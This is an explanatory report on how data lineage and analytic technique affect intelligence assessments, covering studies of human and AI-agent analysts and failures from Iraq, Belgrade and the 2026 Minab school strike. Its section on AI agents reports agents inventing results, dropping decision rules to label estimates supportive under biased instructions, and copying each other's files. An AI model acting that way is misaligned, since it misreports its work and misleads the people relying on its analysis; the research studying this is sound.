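In early 2020 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the US Department of Defense, tested what happens when analysts lose their best source. According to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020), four analysts and a machine learning system had to judge whether a particular ship was in US waters. They had the feed from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships report their positions, so the data more or less contained the answer. The analysts used four methods and the system used two, and all of them placed the ship in US waters.

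DIA then removed the feed, leaving the analysts and the machine with the same social media posts and other reports that mentioned the ship. The machine lowered its confidence more than the analysts did, according to Terry Busch, technical director of the DIA programme behind the test.

This may not mean that the machine's confidence was better calibrated. Busch gave no figures, and lower confidence is an improvement only if the answer has become more likely to be wrong. Suppose the analysts still put the chance that the ship was in US waters at 90 per cent and the machine dropped to 70. If the ship was there, the analysts would have the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. Busch also gave the people who did the machine learning joint credit for the caution, so some of it may have been theirs. The test was also at an early stage, and Malone, a MeriTalk reporter who seems to have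 covered the same online event, describes it as still to come.

In the test, the choice of method made no difference to the answer when the feed was available, but without it, people and the machine read the same material with different degrees of confidence. Good data can make the choice of technique almost irrelevant. Technique can affect the result more when the data are poor, but it can't recover information that the data don't contain.

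A technique can also pass on a fault in the data without any sign of it. In one year of an international social survey, the number 999,996 in the household income column means the person gave no answer. Suppose 1 per cent of people have that code and the others earn 30,000 on average. A program that treats the code as an income will report an average of about 39,700, and a more advanced statistical model will be just as wrong if it starts from the same column.

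Faulty data can even mislead an agency about which technique is better. Suppose the people who label 1,000 test pictures for the warship classifier mistake tugs for fuel barges in 60 of them. Classifier A was trained on labels from the same people and repeats their mistake, while classifier B gets those 60 right. Each makes 40 errors on the other 940 pictures. A matches the labels on 96 per cent of the pictures and B on 90 per cent, but A correctly identifies only 90 per cent of the vessels and B 96 per cent. An agency that relied on this test would buy the worse classifier.

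Gilger's short conference abstract, *AI*, describes a problem particular to intelligence reports. An analyst may rate the source of one paragraph as very trustworthy and the source of the next as inaccurate, but an AI system gives both paragraphs the same weight because the ratings don't reach it in a form it can use. Gilger proposes storing each piece of information separately with its own rating. That sounds sensible, but the abstract contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the ratings would improve accuracy.

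### One dataset, 29 teams

To see how much technique matters, researchers can keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams (61 analysts in total) the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest, and 0.89 means they were 11 per cent lower. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship.

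The teams had made different reasonable choices, such as which other facts about a player to take into account, and used 21 different combinations of those facts. Neither the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the differences in results. So someone who wanted the right answer couldn't have found it by picking the most expert team.

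No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the spread is a little less alarming than it looks. But someone who read only one report might still have misjudged how certain the finding was.

The fixed data set also had a flaw. It recorded each player's club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from the player's whole career. A research team that adjusted for the league might have counted a card a player received in Spain as an English one. Whether that adjustment was a good technique depended on how the data had been collected, and an analyst would need the lineage to know that.

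### AI agents as the analysts

Silberzahn and colleagues took more than a year to run their project. Several research groups have now had AI agents repeat the exercise in hours.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents using four language models run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football data. Each agent had a specified quantity to estimate but chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The results of the analyses that passed still differed, sometimes even in the direction of the effect.

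Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look for results that supported it. The share of agents that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each. On most measures of support, the agents' estimates were close to those of human teams who had worked on the same data. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was right in 10 per cent of its runs with neutral instructions and in 90 per cent when told to select supporting results, although its estimates hardly changed.

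The biased instructions changed how Claude Code got from the numbers to the conclusion. An analyst might decide in advance to accept the hypothesis only if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Under the biased instructions, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule, which let it call almost any set of estimates supportive. A reader who saw only the conclusion could not tell that the rule was missing.

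An agency could accidentally skew a model's assessment by how it words its instructions. If someone asks a language model to find evidence that the warship is about to leave, the model may write "will probably leave port", when a neutral question about the same four items would have produced "may leave port". The transformation record should therefore include the instructions as well as the model's version.

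Researchers disagree about whether a belief alone is enough to bias an agent. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods but not their overall results. But Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing results on nearly the same question. The gap between these agents' results was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

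The difference probably comes from how much choice the agents had at the end. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. After the first round, the two sides had almost identical results. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose a final statistical model. The two groups of researchers also used different language models, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

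Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes. The two sides still disagreed, though the gap was less than half as large as before. Technique can therefore produce a finding that isn't in the data. This is a good reason to be wary of an impressive method applied to thin reporting.

Sometimes a single choice of technique explains nearly all the variation in AI analysts' answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and asked, among other things, how fast trading volume had grown. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was 0.25 points or less.

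Those agents were answering two different questions, and both answers could be right. The phrase "leave port" is similarly ambiguous. A ship that moves from its berth to an anchorage in the outer harbour has left port by one definition but not by another, and a model trained on harbour records must use one of them. For some of the other questions, though, no single choice explained much of the variation. In one case, the most important choice accounted for only 14 per cent.

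Asking the agents to review each other's work barely narrowed the disagreement. Showing them the five best-rated reports narrowed it a great deal, but Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating what they had read. In trial runs, agents had also found and copied each other's files until the researchers separated them. Agreement among ten AI systems may therefore be another case of circular reporting, in which all ten repeat a single analysis.

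### Structured methods for people

The best-known structured method for human analysts is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst counts only the negative scores and ranks the hypothesis with the fewest points against it as the most likely.

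Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, illustrate what this rule can do. Suppose five pieces of evidence give these scores:

| | Scores | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

Hypothesis B wins, although hardly anything supports it and four items strongly support A. The rule rests on the idea that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it. That works for a claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but less well for a claim about one warship, because a single report against it is rarely conclusive.

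Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in the method and use it, and let the others work however they liked. All the analysts read about a detained man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. They learned the size of each tribe and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. They then estimated the probability that he came from each tribe.

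The task has a correct answer because the analysts had all the numbers they needed. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives 46 per cent for one tribe and 31, 15 and 8 per cent for the others. An analyst who went by size alone would have picked the wrong tribe.

The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which pieces of evidence were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Both groups did poorly. A statistical correction helped much more than ACH did. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, if someone had answered 50, 40, 30 and 20, the simplest adjustment would take 10 points off each. They then combined several analysts' answers. The two steps together cut the average error by 61 per cent.

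This experiment is not enough reason to reject ACH, because the analysts had an average of 14 months' experience and real reporting doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of ACH treated the evidence as perfectly accurate, whereas much of an analyst's work is deciding how accurate it is.

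The two groups also behaved more alike than intended. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work and found that 80 per cent of those without ACH training had drawn up a similar table anyway. Most of those with the training didn't follow the rule of counting only negative scores. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH training than of laying out evidence in a table.

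Claims for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) go well beyond the evidence. A US government handbook calls it highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no study. Mandel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. The method may be more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating probabilities, since the group that used it was better at recognising which evidence mattered.

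### What people weigh

Analysts say they want to know about both sources and processing, and in the incidents they recalled, either could destroy trust. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), a study of a US e-commerce company, shows how trust in one can differ from trust in the other. Passi worked at the company as a data scientist for six months while the two researchers studied how its staff decided what to believe.

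One project was meant to predict which people with poor credit would get a car loan. The staff doubted the data from the start. They had credit scores for only about a tenth of the applicants, and those came as ranges that differed between suppliers. One supplier might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500. The company believed that lenders usually approved people with scores over 500. The data scientist couldn't tell who in the 476–525 range was above that line, so he deleted all the records in that range. The model then made correct predictions for 76 per cent of the remaining applicants.

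The 76 per cent accuracy figure excludes the people closest to 500, who were the hardest to classify and whom the model might well have to classify in use. Someone who saw the figure without a record of the deletion would expect too much of the model.

The business staff objected instead that the model's accuracy was unimpressive and that they didn't understand why it made particular decisions. The data scientist could explain how that type of model worked in general, but not why it had judged one applicant more promising than another. His manager proposed a trial run to show whether the model was any good, but without an explanation, the business staff didn't trust it enough even for that. The deleted applicants were a separate problem, so neither cleaner data nor an explanation would have fixed both.

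In another project, two business analysts called a model's results useful within minutes, although only 20 to 30 per cent of the customers that the company's models predicted would leave actually did. The analysts had judged the results by a list of the factors that the models weighed most heavily, which matched what they already believed about their customers. This is worrying for intelligence work because analysts could trust an assessment that fits their expectations without anyone having examined the data or the technique.

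These were people in business, with money at stake and no tradecraft standards to follow. Explanations may matter less to the general public. In *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues presented 1,921 people in 20 countries with imaginary decisions made by algorithms and found no sign that explaining the algorithm affected trust. However, it is easy to do without an explanation when the decision is imaginary. People with a better understanding of statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This result is more relevant to analysts, because it suggests that some technical knowledge makes people more selective about what they trust.

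### How much an analyst needs to know

Ellison argues that analysts need enough technical knowledge to judge what an AI tool produces, but don't need to be able to build or operate one. He would make this knowledge part of standard training for all-source analysts instead of leaving it to specialists.

That includes knowing whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating. A model interpolates when it estimates something within the range of the data it learned from, and extrapolates when it goes beyond that range. Suppose the harbour model learned from ships that took on between 100 and 400 tonnes of fuel. Of the ships that took on 100 tonnes, 20 per cent left within days, compared with 80 per cent of those that took on 400. If the model estimates a 50 per cent chance that a ship taking on 250 tonnes will leave within days, it is interpolating, and the estimate is a reasonable guess.

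Now suppose that the warship takes on 600 tonnes of fuel. A straight line through the same figures gives a 120 per cent chance of departure, which is impossible. Most models cap their estimates, so the analyst would see something like 99 per cent, but that estimate would be no better founded. Perhaps ships take on that much fuel only when they are about to stay in place as floating fuel stores.

Ellison contrasts both kinds of estimate with mechanistic prediction, which relies on understanding how something works. An engineer who knows that the ship's engine is in pieces on the quay can predict that the ship won't sail on Friday, regardless of the fuel figures.

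An analyst doesn't need to know how to train a model to ask whether 600 tonnes is outside the range of its training data, but they do need to know that range, which many records leave out. The question also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. If a model has 50 inputs, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of falling within its training range, all 50 will do so only 36 per cent of the time, so most cases would involve some extrapolation. It is more useful to ask which inputs are out of range, how far out they are and whether the model relies on them.

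Ellison also points out that many intelligence questions concern events that have never happened before, or that depend so much on their time and place that they are effectively unique. There may then be too little data for any model, and analysts will have to rely on theory and their own expertise. Technical training might help an analyst notice the shortage of data, but it would not fix it.

### What an analyst can check

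Analysts can often check a source with skills they already have, such as looking for the post behind a news article. Checking a technique by reading the finished report is much harder. When Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer look for serious errors in summaries of their agents' analyses, 86 per cent passed, even though the agents had reached opposing conclusions. In a sample of 40, a majority of human reviewers with advanced statistical training passed 78 per cent. Each analysis was defensible by itself, but the reviewers couldn't see that the agent had chosen it from 100 analyses.

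A good transformation record makes the technique easier to check. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce the figures in a published immigration study. With the original code, the agents matched every figure except one that the study had misprinted. With only a description of the methods, they got about 1 per cent or less exactly right, though they usually agreed on whether an effect was positive or negative and whether it was significant. Much of the difference came from four data-preparation steps that the published text didn't mention, including how to handle the code 999,996. Such steps are part of both the data and the technique, and a record listing only the sources and the model's name would omit them.

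The other way to check a technique is to run a different one and compare the results. This used to be too expensive for most purposes, but each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Repeating the same technique is also worthwhile. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's analysis can vary between runs with identical settings. It recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

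Which check to do first depends on the situation.

| Situation | What probably matters more | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One source almost settles the question, such as a ship's position signal | Data | Compare it with a source of a different kind |
| Several items may have the same origin | Data | Remove them all together and run the assessment again |
| A filter chose what the model received | Data | Search again with different terms |
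| The reporting is thin or ambiguous | Technique | Run it again with another model and neutral instructions |
| The question has more than one reasonable definition | Technique | Write down the definition and try the alternatives |
| The case is unlike anything in the training data | Both | Ask a specialist for an estimate that doesn't use the model |

If it isn't clear which applies, an analyst can vary both the data and the technique. For example, the agency could have two language models estimate the chance that the warship will leave, first with all four items and then without the two press articles, and average five runs of each.

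| | All four items | Without the press articles |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 75% | 50% |
| Second model | 70% | 45% |

Removing the articles lowers the estimate by 25 points, while changing the model lowers it by 5, so the analyst should spend the remaining time on the dockworker. If the two models had given 75 and 40 per cent for the same four items, it would make more sense to find out why their estimates differed, perhaps by asking a linguist about the verb in the intercept.

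The comparison shows what the estimate depends on but not whether it is right, because both models could have the same error.

Rerunning an analysis also tempts analysts to keep the answer they like. Gao and Xiao guard against this by having one AI agent list the possible choices and another rule out the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. Miao and colleagues suggest reporting how unusual the chosen answer is among all the reasonable ones, a figure they call the m-value. If only 3 of 100 reasonable analyses gave the warship at least as high a chance of leaving as the report did, the m-value would be 0.03, and the commander should be told.

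Both safeguards are incomplete because they depend on someone having thought of the choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recorded in one set of AI analyses didn't fit the list of choices researchers had drawn up beforehand, and that a decision missing from such a list can change the conclusion. An agency that uses a standard list of variations should therefore also keep the full logs, so that analysts can look for choices the list left out.

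## Cases from intelligence agencies and military operations

Intelligence analysts had problems with data lineage long before AI generated any intelligence, and official inquiries have published far more about those failures than about AI-generated intelligence. In most of the earlier failures, someone in the government already knew the fact that would have exposed the mistake.

### Iraq's weapons

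In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them. Nearly all the information about the factories came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure in its 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

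German intelligence questioned Curveball and sent the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which issued almost 100 reports based on them. The commission found that DIA had passed the information on without checking whether he was reliable. A reader could have traced any of those reports back to Curveball without learning whether to believe him. In late 2002 a German official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. Senior CIA officials later disagreed about whether they had heard the warning.

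In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described the factories. One was Curveball, and another was an Iraqi major whom DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002. The major's report stayed in circulation despite DIA's notice, and analysts used it in both the October estimate and Powell's speech.

The major's case shows why an agency has to trace lineage forwards from a source to the judgements that relied on it, as well as in the more familiar direction, from a judgement back to its sources. When a source turns out to be lying, someone has to find every paper that used his reports and tell its readers. If the lineage is recorded in a graph like the one in the PROV standard, software could find those papers by following the derivation links from his reports to everything that came from them.

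In Britain, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), led by the former cabinet secretary Lord Butler, found that a dossier the government published in September 2002 left out caveats from the classified assessments and didn't make clear enough that the intelligence was limited. Butler thought the dossier's wording might have led readers to believe the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

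The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from an Iraqi military source and passed through two other people before reaching the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6). Officials believed that it referred to battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles, but the dossier didn't say so. Butler concluded that the claim shouldn't have appeared without that explanation.

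Secrecy also did damage while officials were drafting the dossier. SIS received a report on Iraqi production of chemical and biological agents from a new source it was still evaluating. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff doubted the dossier's firm language on chemical weapons, but they weren't allowed to see the report, which was supposed to resolve their doubts. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003. Butler thought it was wrong to keep it from the people best able to judge it.

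Better records would have given readers good reasons to be less certain, but they wouldn't have revealed that Iraq had no such weapons. Both inquiries also criticised how analysts reasoned. Iraq had hidden weapons in the past, and many analysts assumed that it was doing so again.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

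CIA officers had the target agency's street address but no map that showed the building. They estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, which works only if the numbers line up from one street to the next. Street numbers don't always line up, and the officers' estimate gave the embassy's location instead.

Other officials should have caught the error when they checked the target against databases of places that US forces must not hit. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases had its new address. American diplomats had visited the new building, so the government had the correct information, but not where target reviewers would look. The target then passed several reviews. Like the two press articles in the warship example, these reviews were not independent, since each relied on databases with the same gap.

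One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues so, but did not suspect that it was an embassy. No one who heard about the doubt stopped the strike.

Coordinates look equally precise whether they come from a survey or a guess, so a record reading "position estimated from street numbers" might have prompted a reviewer to ask for better evidence. Even a full lineage record wouldn't have listed the embassy's new address, because nobody had used it to choose the target, so someone would still have had to look for it.

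China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Tenet's testimony is detailed, but he led the agency that had nominated the target.

### Labels and drafts

After Butler's review, SIS appointed a senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting, and the government created the post now called Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The US response included the common rules on sourcing. These reforms dealt mainly with human sources and analysts, and agencies are now adapting them to AI.

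NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label is one of the few working examples that an agency has described in public. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software writes the label from information included with each product. This makes it practical to label every product, but the label can only be as accurate as that information.

The label's distinction between interpreting an image and distributing the product is useful. If an analyst identified the warship and software only distributed the report, the reader can trust the identification as much as any other by that analyst. If software identified the ship, the reader will want to know how often it misidentifies ships.

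The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) hasn't mentioned a field for the image's age, the earlier image the software compared it with, or the model's accuracy on that kind of object. Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that nobody had worked on the products labelled "machine-generated", but he also wanted people to double-check AI output in work such as targeting and warning. A commander can't tell from the label whether anyone has checked the output.

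The label marking a detection as machine-generated may also get lost. NGA says other platforms across the armed forces receive detections from its NGA Maven system. If one of them displays a ship as a dot on a map without the label, an officer won't know that a machine put it there. NGA has separately started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models. The officer could learn from the accreditation whether the model is any good, but only if the dot still carries the model's name.

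Less is public about how the CIA drafts with AI, and outsiders can't tell what checks its first AI-generated report went through. The agency's planned tool for checking drafts against its standards could easily flag a missing endnote. But the Iraqi major's report would probably have passed, because it came from a real agency and had a date and a source. To catch it, the tool would need DIA's fabrication notice and a way to match the notice to that report.

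British agencies disclose even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by a campaign group that opposes much state surveillance, used leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements to try to work out how they use AI. It concluded that they use it almost entirely in secret and are exempt from many of the rules that bind other public bodies. SIS and GCHQ may check the sources behind AI summaries very well, but how they do so is not publicly known.

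### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead. It has identified 123 of them as children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media give higher figures.

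Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump has continued to question this. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarized press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

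The US target database was out of date and still treated the school as a military site. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

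A newer picture may not have been enough. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, the entrances and the play area were all visible, and it would have been more up to date than the description attached to it. To notice the mismatch, someone had to compare the picture with one from before 2015, or look at it without already believing that it showed a naval base.

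At least one analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 U.S. senators (2026). The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

Those reviews may have made things worse if each one left a fresh date on the entry, because a target developer could have taken "reviewed 2024" to mean that someone had confirmed the building's use in 2024. The record needed separate dates for the picture, for the judgement that the building was military, and for the last time anyone tested that judgement. It also needed to name whoever was responsible for keeping it up to date. The database assigns each target to an agency for this purpose, but a person who knew the process could tell the Washington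 Post only that this one probably belonged to either DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines surveillance, intelligence and logistics data for planning strikes. It is separate from NGA Maven, though both grew out of the same Pentagon project. The Maven Smart System helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The Washington Post reports that, while planners prepared the campaign, the system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also cites senior officials as saying that it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The version US forces used drew partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude.

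None of this establishes what the software did with the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who built the target list. They think the compound had probably been on that list for years before the war. A former defence official told the Post much the same. Maven may still have moved the school up the list, but that would be a different fault from wrongly listing it in the first place.

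Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have found the school. That may be true of software instructed to search the internet or compare old and new images. Reviewers could request an automated image comparison if they noticed something odd about a target, but it isn't known whether anyone did. A program that received only the target database would have had no more evidence that the "naval facility" label was wrong than a person reading the same entry.

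Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). So far, the public evidence doesn't rule out a software fault either. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A log of what Maven received, recommended and showed its users would resolve most of these questions, and the Pentagon has that log if it exists.

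US rules require people to vet and approve every target, whether or not AI suggested it. Lawyers take part, and a three-star commander usually gives the final approval. Military experts told Albergotti that they would have taken the building off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, but a lawyer who sees it described as a "naval facility" does not have that reason to object.

The list of protected sites should have been a second safeguard, as it should have been in Belgrade. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon office responsible for preventing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that officials knew the list was out of date. The Trump administration then cut the office, which stopped its work updating the list.

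The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that told users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. The most serious allegation is in a later CNN article (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*), which says that senior commanders, in a rush to supply targets, bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If this is right, the commanders had the most important part of the lineage record in front of them and did not act on it.

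The alerts may have been too common to be useful, though none of these reports states how many targets had one. Suppose 1 per cent of database entries were wrong, and alerts appeared on 80 per cent of all entries, including every wrong one. An alert would then raise the chance that an entry was wrong only from 1 to 1.25 per cent, and a busy officer would soon learn to click past it. A specific warning, such as "An analyst thinks this is now a school", would have been much harder to ignore.

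Checking every old entry would have been laborious but feasible. At half an hour each, comparing old and new images of 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one 40-hour week for about 13 analysts, and the senators say the administration spent weeks planning the war. But difficult sites would have taken longer, and planners were adding hundreds of new targets in the final weeks.

| Reported fault | Record that would have exposed it | What is publicly known about that record |
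|---|---|---|
| The database described a school as a military site. | Separate dates for the image and for the judgement about the building's use | Alerts marked the intelligence as old. |
| Target developers didn't see the 2019 remark. | A link from every note about a site to its entry in the target database | The two systems weren't connected. |
| Later reviews didn't correct the entry. | What each reviewer looked at and concluded | Nothing |
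| Maven may have suggested the school or moved it up the list. | A log of the data and alerts it received and the results it displayed | Nothing |
| Commanders bypassed the alerts. | Who overrode each alert, when and why | Investigators interviewed service members, but the findings are secret. |

Only the fourth row is about AI, and it has the least public evidence. The first three faults could have happened without AI, and very similar ones did in 1999. AI could still have made them more dangerous by shortening the time between an old entry and a strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Post that getting current and accurate data into a model had been the biggest challenge from the start.

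### Who is telling the story

The public accounts of Minab are easy to overcount because they share sources. The 2019 remark appears in the senators' letter, in The Decoder and in a second letter, from Kaine (2026), who also signed the first. The Decoder took it from the Los Angeles Times, and both letters rely on press reports. The Associated Press has a similar account from an unnamed US official, who may be one of the Los Angeles Times' sources. These accounts therefore come from at most two lines of reporting, and possibly one. The report that alerts were ignored comes from CNN's three anonymous sources, even when other outlets repeat it.

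Anonymous officials can also have reasons to prefer one explanation. Someone who worked on Maven might want to blame the database, and someone who maintained the database might want to blame the commanders. In March, the Post's sources disagreed about what the United States had thought the building was. One said officials had identified it as a factory, and another wondered if they had mistaken it for a nearby arms depot. CNN's sources later mentioned a naval base.

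An official review could settle some of this, but the usual one hadn't started by early July. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen, the Pentagon didn't request that review, and Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official disputed that this was improper and said the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review. Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from the mistake. Kaine has asked the Pentagon what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens next. The answers would be useful even if the cause of this strike remains in dispute.

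Famous failures are also a poor guide to how often lineage records work. If an analyst reads an old note, finds a school and takes the school off the target list, no newspaper reports it. To find out whether age alerts help, investigators would need to know how many targets had an alert, how many didn't, and how many in each group turned out to be wrong. US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month. Minab had an alert and was wrong, but nobody outside the government has figures for the other targets.

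Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies current practice could make the same errors faster. He added that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.
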